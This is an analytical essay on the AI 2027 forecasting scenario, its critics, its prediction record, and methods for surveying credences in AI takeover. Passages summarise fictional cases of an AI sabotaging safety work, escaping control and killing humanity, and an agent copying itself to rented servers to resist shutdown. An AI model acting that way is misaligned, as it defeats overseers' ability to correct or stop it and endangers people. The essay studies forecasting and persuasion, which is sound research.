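*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a single story, whereas the forecasters in those contests gave numerical answers to separate questions. The story runs month by month from clumsy AI agents in mid-2025 to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) at the end of 2027. Critics and defenders have argued since then about whether so much detail misleads people or makes them think harder.

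In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals the company's best model early in 2027, and AI takes over the coding and then the rest of the research. Staff find signs that the newest system is sabotaging safety work, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, AI systems end up running everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work.

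Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led a team of four who wrote the content of *AI 2027*. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it "in an engaging style", as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it. The website has a panel of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls, and appendices that contain forecasts, including of computing power, the date of automated coding and the goals an AI might develop.

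### How likely the authors thought it was

Eli Lifland, one of the four, discussed this in Filan's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview recorded some months before its release in August. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, they tried to write what they thought most likely. On smaller ones they had to pick something, and Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI adopts. The most memorable event in the race ending is the AI killing everyone. Many of the team put the chance of that close to 50%, even assuming that a misaligned AI had already taken control, and Lifland was below that by the time of the interview.

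Writing down the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future either. Lifland's example is a wild event with a 3% chance each month. The likeliest course for any given month is that it doesn't happen, but over 30 months the chance of at least one such event is

$$1-0.97^{30}\approx 60\%.$$

A story that always took the most likely next step would leave out surprises and be too calm. The scenario therefore had to include some, and each one was unlikely.

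Readers remembered the year in the title of *AI 2027* better than any other detail. Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which he leads. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to a later year would have been a lot of work, so the team made few changes of that kind. A detailed story takes much more work to revise than a number does, and it can fall behind what its writers believe.

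The authors also defended 2027 as close to the most likely year for AGI to arrive, which is compatible with a later median. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is an 82% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

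Many readers seem to have taken the date of the story for a forecast, which is easy to do when the date is also in the title. The AI Futures Project lists newspaper articles that implied its team had been confident about 2027, or that exaggerated the change in the team's views by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians. On the project's blog, a reader accused Kokotajlo of having told everyone that there was a year left, maybe two. He replied that the team had said all along that it didn't know when AGI would come, and that its medians were later than 2027.

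### Objections to the story

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025) that the scenario owes its persuasiveness to narrative technique. He called it a masterful exercise in vividness and compared its appeal to the Linda problem. He wrote that the story tends to move to another topic where a forecast would have to explain how one AI system leads to a better one. For example, readers learn about a powerful new system from a scene in which the president hears a briefing about it. A reader absorbed in the scene may not notice that the technical step is missing.

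Marcus also multiplied probabilities. He supposed that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives about 4 in 100 billion. He meant this as a generous illustration, but the answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. If each development had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the product would be about 6%, more than a billion times higher. The developments also aren't independent. Lifland pointed out to Filan that if AI automates coding very soon, this will have taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people expected, so the next steps will probably take less too. Marcus says that if a step arrives late, the rest of the timeline moves back. That would make the scenario's dates wrong without ruling out a takeover.

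His criticism that the scenario lacks alternatives is more convincing. He notes that the two endings share everything up to the committee's vote, and that superintelligence arrives in both. In neither ending does progress stall or do the agents stay unreliable for ten years. Readers see two detailed futures with rapid progress and none without it, and support theory predicts that this kind of imbalance will inflate the probability they assign to rapid progress.

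Some critics go further and object to treating a story's coherence as evidence at all, because an equally coherent story can end differently. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British government's GO-Science in June 2026, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five "internally coherent, contrasting futures". If all five are coherent, coherence can't be a reason to think one of them is more likely than the others.

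### Objections to the models

Other critics looked at the calculations behind the date. The main forecast used *time horizons*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can usually complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found time horizons doubling every few months. The authors put 45% on this continuing at a steady exponential rate, 45% on a faster curve and 10% on a slower one. On the faster curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

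$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}.$$

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a millionth of a second. Today's abilities therefore make no difference to the final date. A curve with this property needs strong support, and this one had little. Other curves fit the same few data points about as well and reach a time horizon of only a few months of work by 2030.

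Lifland's defence is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite, which requires faster-than-exponential growth at some point. This is a reasonable argument that growth will speed up in this way, but it doesn't establish when. He told Filan that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape may be the method's biggest limitation. He also said that titotal, a critic who examined the model closely, had made good points that led to corrections, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this sort of forecasting in general. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

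These faults are separate from the ones Marcus found in the storytelling. Cutting the scenes wouldn't repair the curve, and readers could still believe a scene because it is vivid even if the model were perfect. But the two problems can make each other worse, because few readers will check the appendix, yet its presence makes the story look better supported. Marcus thought the appendix was thoughtful but complained that it showed only that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027, and that the main text left out this uncertainty. The model also supported the plot less directly than a reader might assume. Lifland said that the story used the forecasts of computing power more or less directly, while the forecasts of dates came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning.

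### The case for writing it out

The best argument for detailed scenarios is that gaps in a plan are hard to see when the plan is vague. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is still acting in their own interest. Someone who proposes retraining workers displaced by AI has to say which jobs they will move to, and what happens if AI learns those jobs too. Someone who proposes making AI companies legally liable for harm has to explain how that helps in late 2027, when the fictional company OpenBrain suspects its own system but has a rival two months behind.

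The essay's most persuasive example is a mistake that the authors caught in their own work. In a later scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. While writing the scene, they realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it to an earlier part of the story, and their real policy priorities changed too. Someone could have noticed the gap without writing a story, but it is easy to miss when simply saying that the two countries should agree to pause.

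Something similar happened with the slowdown ending. Lifland told Filan that the team tried for a while to write a good outcome that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. This is some evidence that a good outcome is hard to reach, though it may also reflect what these particular writers find believable.

Detail should also invite specific disagreement, because a reader can point to a month and say that its events wouldn't happen. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote, considering how much attention *AI 2027* got. The corrections that changed his forecast came from people who had examined the model's equations and code, where it is much easier to show an error than in a scene with the president.

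### A useful check that can still mislead

Passing a consistency test should raise a credence a little, and failing one should lower it a lot. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of being workable. If it is workable, its supporters have a 90% chance of being able to write a plausible story about it. If it isn't, they still have a 60% chance, because they can skate over the weak part. Writing the story successfully should then raise the credence only to

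$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}\approx 39\%,$$

while failing to write one should lower it to about 10%. A writer who has spent a year on the story and now feels 60% sure has learned something real and also become overconfident.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It says in its essay that a plausible story isn't enough to make a policy good, and that writing a scenario can make people more confident while they are still confused about parts they glossed over. It calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk, and warns in a footnote that a future described in detail is easier to imagine and so seems more likely. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns that anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario. The project is responding by writing more scenarios, and in July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, about how governments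 should act. Several scenarios from one team may still share that team's assumptions.

Lifland's impression is that many people who read *AI 2027* moved in the right direction by taking early AGI more seriously, while Marcus's is that readers took fiction too seriously. Neither offers measurements of what readers believed before and after reading it. Both could be right about different readers, or even about the same reader.

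The authors' own forecasts are better evidence, since they spent far longer with the story than anyone else. Between January 2024 and publication, Kokotajlo's median moved a year later, while Lifland's moved seven years earlier, from 2038 to 2031. Kokotajlo's shift is some evidence against the idea that immersion in a scenario simply makes it seem nearer, though he had less room to move earlier. Lifland's shift gives the idea some support. He attributes most of the shift to early versions of the timeline model and to better benchmark results than he expected. But he writes that he forgets the reason for a three-year shift in mid-2024 and thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned from their arguments or just become used to their conclusion, and he probably can't tell which.

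### How the forecasts changed

The table gives the two authors' median forecasts for AGI, which here means AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
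| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August their medians for AGI moved slightly earlier again, but the project now forecasts what would happen if only technical limits slowed AI down, so the newest dates aren't strictly comparable with the old ones.

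The authors have revised their forecasts in both directions and given reasons, as people do when they follow evidence rather than defend a story. Yet after more than two years of work on the same scenarios, their forecasts still differ by several years. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed this out and received a reply conceding that it was somewhat concerning. People can evidently agree on a detailed story and still disagree about when, or whether, to expect it.

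### The scenario's record so far

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The project judged most of the descriptive predictions on pace. One exception was that by the end of 2025 AI helped a good deal with coding but less with the rest of AI research, which is close to what Marcus had expected.

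The latest assessment, from August 2026, puts the speed at 70–90%. It rates the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", looks wrong, because the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged Chinese companies' AI projects. The largest error was about public attention, which hadn't grown in the project's chosen survey.

Some of these grades depend on the authors' own choices. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, not 65%. Progress in time horizons was slightly ahead of a typical run of the original model but only two-thirds as fast as on a graph that the team had shared, which contained an error. In August, one of the authors suggested that they should perhaps have left out public attention because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a fair point, but it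 would be more convincing if it had been made before the score was known. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why predictions about the fictional system Agent-1 counted as mostly correct when no real model had reached the abilities shown for it on the project's own graph. *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone unconnected with the authors, lists the evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its verdict.

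Grading by speed also favours the story. The project calculates that at 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027. This assumes that events are following the predicted path, only more slowly. The project does consider whether they are taking a different path, but a single speed can't show this. If AI became excellent at coding and then advanced no further, the speed would look high until the story failed.

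### Why a partly true story doesn't settle the probability

Most of the predictions that have come due are ones that people with very different expectations could share. Suppose a reader gave a 20% credence to futures like *AI 2027* and 80% to futures in which coding agents also improve quickly but people stay in control. If the events of 2025 and 2026 had a 60% chance in the first kind of future and a 40% chance in the second, seeing them should raise the 20% only to

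$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.4}\approx 27\%.$$

The claims that separate the two kinds of future come later in the story, when the AI acquires goals of its own, hides them and escapes control. A reader who takes the accuracy of the early chapters as proof of the later ones is giving the evidence too much weight. Part of the story's pull may come from familiarity, since readers who follow the news have now seen much of the plot both there and in the scenario.

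Even what happens by the end of 2027 won't show who gave the story the right probability. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by then. If AGI doesn't arrive, newspapers will probably report that Kokotajlo was wrong, although he gave that outcome about an 80% chance. If it does arrive, he will look like a worse forecaster than someone who said 90% because the story gripped them.

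## Which ways of asking reduce these effects

Researchers surveying people about AI takeover can't change which films and articles those people have already seen, but they can choose how to ask. Psychologists and forecasters have proposed several practices that might help, most of which target only one mechanism. A practice that lowers people's estimates hasn't necessarily improved them, since the estimates may already have been too low. Researchers can check estimates of risks such as lightning against records, but for a takeover they can only check whether a practice makes answers depend less on things that aren't evidence.

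### Judging claims at the first reading

Judging whether a claim is true when first reading it removes most of the effect of repetition, so a survey could ask readers to rate each premise of an argument as they reach it. The protection seems to fade after about two days, so the survey should ask for the final credence in the same session. Rating premises can't help with claims that people took in years ago. It might also lead readers to stick to their first rating to stay consistent, even after reading a good objection.

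Early judgment may help because it keeps people thinking about truth. If so, distracting them should strengthen the effect of repetition. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024) predicted this in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, but across their three experiments, repetition had less effect on distracted people. In the first experiment, 132 people saw 18 trivia claims. Some had to count the vowels in an underlined word or decide whether the thing it named was bigger than a shoebox, while others just read. Ten minutes later, they all rated these claims and 18 new ones. Distraction made no difference in this experiment.

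Ly and colleagues suggest that distracted people think less about what a claim means and so form fewer connections in memory, which fits the referential theory. Distraction would therefore be a poor remedy in a survey about AI, because it would reduce the influence of familiarity by making readers understand the argument less well.

Warnings are easier to add, but their effect is small at best. Ly and colleagues cite studies in which warning people about false statements reduced but did not remove the effect of repetition, though the larger analysis by Ye and colleagues found no reliable reduction. A survey could remind people that much of what they have heard about AI comes from fiction, but they would still have to work out which of their beliefs came from there and how much to adjust.

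### Reasons on the other side

Another common piece of advice is to consider the opposite by looking for reasons why a first answer might be wrong. This should offset one-sided lists of reasons, which inflate estimates according to support theory. A credence of 30% could be too high or too low, so survey designers should ask for reasons in both directions.

AI Impacts came closest to testing this on AI risk, in the poll where counterarguments mostly lowered people's estimates. But AI Impacts wrote the counterarguments itself, and readers may take a researcher's list as a hint about the right answer.

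Asking people for their own reasons avoids suggesting reasons to them, but asking for many can increase bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed this in 2002 with hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable all along. Thinking of other ways an event could have turned out is supposed to reduce this bias, but it grew when they asked people for ten such thoughts instead of two. People found it hard to produce ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have turned out differently.

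This is a form of the ease-of-retrieval effect, whose best-known version failed in several large replications, so the danger may be smaller than it looked in 2002. A survey can easily avoid it by asking for two or three reasons on each side. A harder problem is that people will list whatever comes to mind first. If the first reasons they think of for expecting a takeover are scenes from films, asking for reasons could bring in the material it was meant to keep out.

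### Rival scenarios and base rates

Writing several scenarios with different endings should make forecasters less swayed by any one story, just as jurors are less swayed by one account when they hear a second coherent one. But it could also make every ending seem more likely, as it did for Tetlock's experts.

An obvious correction is to make people divide exactly 100% among the scenarios, but their answers may then depend on how the researcher has divided up the future. Someone with no firm view who spreads the probability evenly will give takeover 75% if the survey describes three kinds of takeover and one future without a takeover, but 25% if it describes one kind of takeover and three futures without one. A researcher could measure this effect by showing different people different divisions and comparing their answers.

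Showing people a probability for each scenario can also mislead them, because people sometimes average numbers that they should add. If five routes to a takeover each have a 4% chance, and no two can happen together, the total risk from them is 20%, but a reader who averages the numbers will conclude that it is 4%.

To limit the influence of vivid details, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and only then consider what is special about the case. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, asked the host how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her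 answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether such comparisons help on average.

Forecasters can't look up a takeover in the same way, so they have to choose what to compare it with. The sceptical and concerned groups in the institute's eight-week project chose different comparisons, which helps explain their very different forecasts. The method removes the details of a scenario like Mara's, but familiarity can still influence which comparison seems natural.

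Karger suggests working up gradually to questions with no past record. The chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now is harder to estimate than this year's chance, because technology may change it, but past deaths still provide some evidence. If a way of asking improves answers to questions like this, that is at least some reason to use it on questions with no record.

### Text that is harder to read

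If easy reading makes a claim seem true, a researcher might try a font that is harder to read, hoping to slow people down and get them to think. In one well-known experiment, people solved more trick maths problems when the font was hard to read. In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved.

Blurring the text of a forecast might make readers less sure of their views, as it did with the story about assisted dying, but for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. Some readers would also give up halfway. It seems better to make every version of a text equally easy to read, as Hou and colleagues tried to do.

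### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute got a far larger effect by changing how people gave their answers. It asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then went back to the same people with a list of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and some lower still, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. For human extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

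In log-odds, the change for AI was

$$\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98}-\ln\frac{1}{29{,}999{,}999}\approx -3.9+17.2=13.3.$$

The sceptical and concerned groups, who had disagreed about AI for years, were 5.8 apart at the start of the institute's eight-week project. The new format moved the public's median by more than twice that amount, even though respondents received no new facts about AI.

The form of the answer and the list of examples both changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The list clearly had some influence, because when the institute removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people just chose the lowest number left. Karger said they might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In either case, the X they filled in doesn't precisely measure their credence.

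The 2% may be no better, because people usually meet percentages between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because it is the smallest number that comes naturally. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant the chance was zero, she said it was maybe 15%, a number someone else might have used to express alarm.

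The form of a number also changes how large a risk feels. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find a risk less threatening as a percentage than as a frequency, so 5% feels smaller than 5 in 100. This could explain part of the institute's result. If 1 in 50 feels riskier than 2%, a person who wants to convey "a small risk" has to pick a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. But the format can also produce errors in the other direction, because some people see the larger number in "1 in 700" and think it is a greater risk than 1 in 500.

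There is a separate reason to distrust an answer as low as 1 in 30 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for a tiny risk gives the right number only if the argument itself is sound. The total risk is

$$P(\text{disaster})=P(\text{sound})\,p_1+P(\text{flawed})\,p_2,$$

where $p_1$ is the risk if the argument is sound and $p_2$ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose someone's reasons for ruling out extinction have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that if they are wrong the risk is 1 in 1,000. The second term alone is then 1 in a million, 30 times the median answer. Hardly anyone who filled in the survey can have been sure enough of their reasons to justify 1 in 30 million. That doesn't make 2% correct, since many numbers lie between the two.

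Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If that is right, any survey about extinction will raise the probability that respondents give it. The institute planned to test simple comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike, and to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves when they judge very small risks. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events than others, but Karger wasn't yet sure the results were reliable.

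At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. They would probably shift less than the public, since many of them had settled on a number long before. But the public's shift was so large that even a tenth of it, 1.3 in log-odds, would lower an expert's forecast from 5% to about 1.4%.

For now, a survey could show each answer as both a percentage and a frequency as people enter it ("2%, or 1 in 50") and let them revise it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using more than one format when presenting risks, and the same reasoning should apply when people state them. Researchers could also vary the list of examples between respondents. If the answers change with the list, as they did in the follow-up, the survey shouldn't report them as probabilities.

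### A date or a probability

Researchers who survey people about future AI usually ask either fixed-date questions (how likely is an event by a certain year?) or fixed-probability questions (by what year will the event have a certain chance, such as 50%, of having happened?). Answers to both should lie on the same curve, which gives the person's probability that the event will have happened by each year. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey of AI researchers, found that the choice of question type affected the answers to all of its prediction questions.

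Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, provide a more detailed comparison. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive the world from a first-person point of view. Some people got the fixed-date questions and others the fixed-probability ones. Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers so that they could compare the two groups in any year. The researchers' medians were:

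| Year | Probability, from fixed-date questions | Probability, from fixed-probability questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 22% | 8% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% |

The two groups gave almost the same answers for 2050, and the dates at which they reached 50% did not differ reliably. But the gaps were large for 2030 (1.1 in log-odds) and 2100 (1.3). A survey that reported only the median date would not have shown these gaps. The public's answers followed the same pattern.

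Part of the gap for 2100 arises because the fixed-probability questions didn't allow the answer "never". When asked separately, the researchers gave an average chance of 29% that no AI system would ever have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't name a year by which they think the chance reaches 90%. The missing option doesn't explain the gap for 2030, though. Forcing people to name a year should make their forecasts earlier and so raise the probability for 2030, but it was lower in the group that got the fixed-probability questions.

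A fixed-probability question would work even worse for an AI takeover. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a takeover ever happens has no year to give for 10%. If they have to name one, they must answer as though a takeover will happen sooner or later, as it would in a story. A fixed-date question with a separate question about whether a takeover will ever happen avoids this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* dealt with the disagreement between the two kinds of answer by averaging them. That is a reasonable way to produce a single curve, but the truth may not lie in the middle, and anyone who sees only the average won't know how far apart the two sets of answers were.

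### Whether the question suggests a threat

Some researchers think that the way surveys ask about extinction is enough to promote the idea. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that they focused on how much to worry instead of on careful analysis of each risk.

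Dietterich's most specific complaint was that some questions told people to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts this, and he thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The assumption does affect what an answer means. A researcher who gives such machines a 70% chance of ever existing, and extinction a 5% chance if they do, has a credence of

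$$0.7\times 0.05=3.5\%$$

in extinction by that route. A headline that reports 5% leaves out the "if". Asking for both numbers would solve this part of the problem.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She added that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that views within AI Impacts varied more than people think. This is a good defence of asking about extinction and of the people who asked, but it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers. Wording did matter within the survey, since the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance depended on the version of the question. To test Dietterich's claim, a survey could randomly assign some researchers to a version that first asks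 about the good and bad effects of AI in general, then compare their later answers about extinction with those of the other researchers.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who later regretted taking part, objected that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Vague questions do encourage people to fill in whatever story they know. But adding mechanisms could worsen the problem that worries Dietterich, because unpacking tends to raise estimates. If the question covers only one mechanism, a careful respondent should give a lower number, since other routes to extinction no longer count.

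The AI researchers in the survey on subjective experience gave the more specific event a lower probability. Their median estimate was 70% that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100, but only 40% for one able to feel pain and suffering. The second estimate should be lower, because a system that suffers must have subjective experience. The forecasters in Istanbul rated the more specific event as more likely, but each saw only one version, while the AI researchers answered both questions and had a chance to notice how they were related.

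The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid vagueness by writing long definitions. Karger said its staff had found definitions of AI risk ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, and spent about six months writing their own for the 2022 tournament. Sharing a definition means forecasters are answering the same question, but those in the tournament still disagreed about AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Vague wording therefore can't have been the main cause of their disagreement. Because they all got the same definitions, the tournament can't show how much the definitions helped.

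### Language models as judges

A researcher could also give the matched versions to a language model instead of a person. Someone who has read Mara's story can't forget it before reading the numbered premises, but the same model can judge each version in a new conversation with no record of the other.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a procedure that would suit this purpose. The prompt contains the evidence and the event, but not what anyone might do or stand to gain or lose. The researchers give it to the model five times, each in a separate context, and average the five probabilities. They keep the model's probability separate from its decisions, whereas many surveys of people ask about worry and likelihood together.

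The procedure doesn't make a model neutral. Averaging reduces random variation between answers, but if every answer is 5 points too high, the average will be too. Models are trained on text that people wrote, including film plots and many repetitions of the same claims about AI. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier conversation's text but not the effects of training. The training data may therefore have included the argument for takeover more often than any human respondent has encountered it, and the model's answers can't show how much of its credence comes from that repetition.

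A researcher who wants to use a model as a judge should test it first. If, over many runs, it gives a higher probability after Mara's story than after the premises, the story form has influenced it. If the two probabilities match, both may still be too high. Karger also worked on a study that found that language model assistants improve the accuracy of human forecasters. Accuracy on questions that researchers can score is a good sign, but it doesn't show that a model would be unaffected by a well-known story about an event that has never happened.

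### How much evidence supports each practice

In the table, "direct" evidence comes from questions about AI risk, and "indirect" evidence comes from other topics. "Absent" means that only reasoning supports the practice. Direct evidence that a practice changes answers does not show that it makes them more accurate.

| Practice | What it targets | How it can backfire | Evidence for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
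| Judging each claim at first reading | Repetition | The benefit fades within days, and first answers may stick | Indirect |
| Warning about false or fictional sources | Repetition | People don't know which beliefs to adjust | Indirect, and weak |
| Supplying counterarguments | One-sided lists of reasons | Readers may take them as a hint | Direct, but without random assignment |
| Asking for a few reasons on each side | One-sided lists of reasons | Film scenes may come to mind first, and long lists are hard to produce | Indirect |
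| Writing rival scenarios | The pull of a single story | Every scenario can come to seem likelier | Indirect |
| Starting from base rates | Vivid detail | The choice of comparison can decide the answer | Indirect |
| Making text harder to read | Ease of reading | Readers become less sure for an irrelevant reason | Indirect, and mostly negative |
| "1 in X" answers with known risks | Percentages that are too coarse for small risks | People copy numbers from the list | Direct, for a very large change in answers |
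| Fixed dates with a "never" option | Questions that assume the event will happen | Probabilities for early dates may be too high | Indirect |
| Varying the wording at random | Questions that suggest a threat | Added mechanisms can raise estimates | Direct, for a change in answers |
| Long, exact definitions | Stories that fill in a vague question | Listing outcomes may raise estimates | Absent |

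## A procedure for separating argument from familiarity

No published experiment seems to have given people the same argument for AI takeover as a story and as a list of premises and then compared the probabilities they gave. The procedure proposed here would do this. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, usually on other topics.

1. Ask people for their credence in an AI takeover by a fixed date before they read anything.
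2. Reduce the argument to its premises.
3. Add other routes to a takeover and routes that avoid one, and give both sides equal length.
4. Write matched versions and assign each person one of them at random.
5. Ask for the credence again immediately after the reading.
6. Only then ask how easy the text was, how familiar its ideas were and how absorbed the person became.
7. Ask for the credence once more after a few weeks.

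### Writing out the premises

People leave many premises unstated when they argue about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. A typical argument had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers stated over 90% of their factual premises but only about two-thirds of their causal ones. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing permanent control of superintelligence would be like keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a century or more. His argument also needs the premise that nobody has ever done this, which he didn't state. An outline should include such premises, because otherwise readers have to guess what a story might show them.

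Four or five premises is probably a sensible number. Long chains can push estimates down, but Carlsmith warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. Any one chain covers only some of the routes to a takeover, so the third step adds others. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is a useful source for these. It uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster, and it includes measures that could prevent one.

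Arguments that a takeover won't happen are harder to find in a usable form. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out sceptics' arguments as numbered premises, but one of them concludes only that there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios, which someone could accept and still think a takeover fairly likely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a more suitable argument on the podcast. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

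The routes should also be about equally strong. *The paradox of argument strength* reports experiments in which adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made it less persuasive, apparently because people averaged the arguments instead of adding them up. A weak second route to takeover could therefore lower people's credence in a takeover, although another route can't make one less probable. Researchers can reduce this problem by having other people rate the routes first and keeping those with similar ratings.

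### Four versions of the argument

The design uses four groups. Each group reads the argument as either a story or an outline, and either complete or without a premise it needs. Every group also reads the other routes in the same format as the main argument, so story readers get a short story in which people keep control as well as one in which they lose it.

The researchers could remove the third premise of the takeover argument, that some agents will be able to prevent a shutdown. In the outline, they could replace it with a sentence of the same length that repeats the second premise, that agents will have a reason to prevent one. In the story, the agent would no longer copy itself onto rented servers. Mara would cancel its passwords at breakfast, and it would keep running without explanation. Neither text would then give any reason to think an agent could resist a shutdown, but readers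 of the story may not notice because the plot still moves smoothly.

The difference in credence between story readers and outline readers measures the effect of telling the argument as a story. The difference between the intact and broken versions measures how sensitive readers are to the argument's structure. If removing the premise lowers credences less among story readers than among outline readers, the story is probably making the gap harder to notice.

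The closest precedent is an experiment by Schreiner, Appel and colleagues, in *Argument Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories*. They had 82 German students read four short stories in which a character gave three reasons for a claim, for instance that smoothies are unhealthy. The researchers used the reasons that other students had rated strongest and weakest for each claim. They also shuffled the paragraphs of half the stories to disrupt the plot, and kept all versions of a story similar in length and difficulty. Strong reasons led to slightly more agreement than weak ones (3.74 against 3.51 out of 7). Shuffling had no reliable overall effect on agreement.

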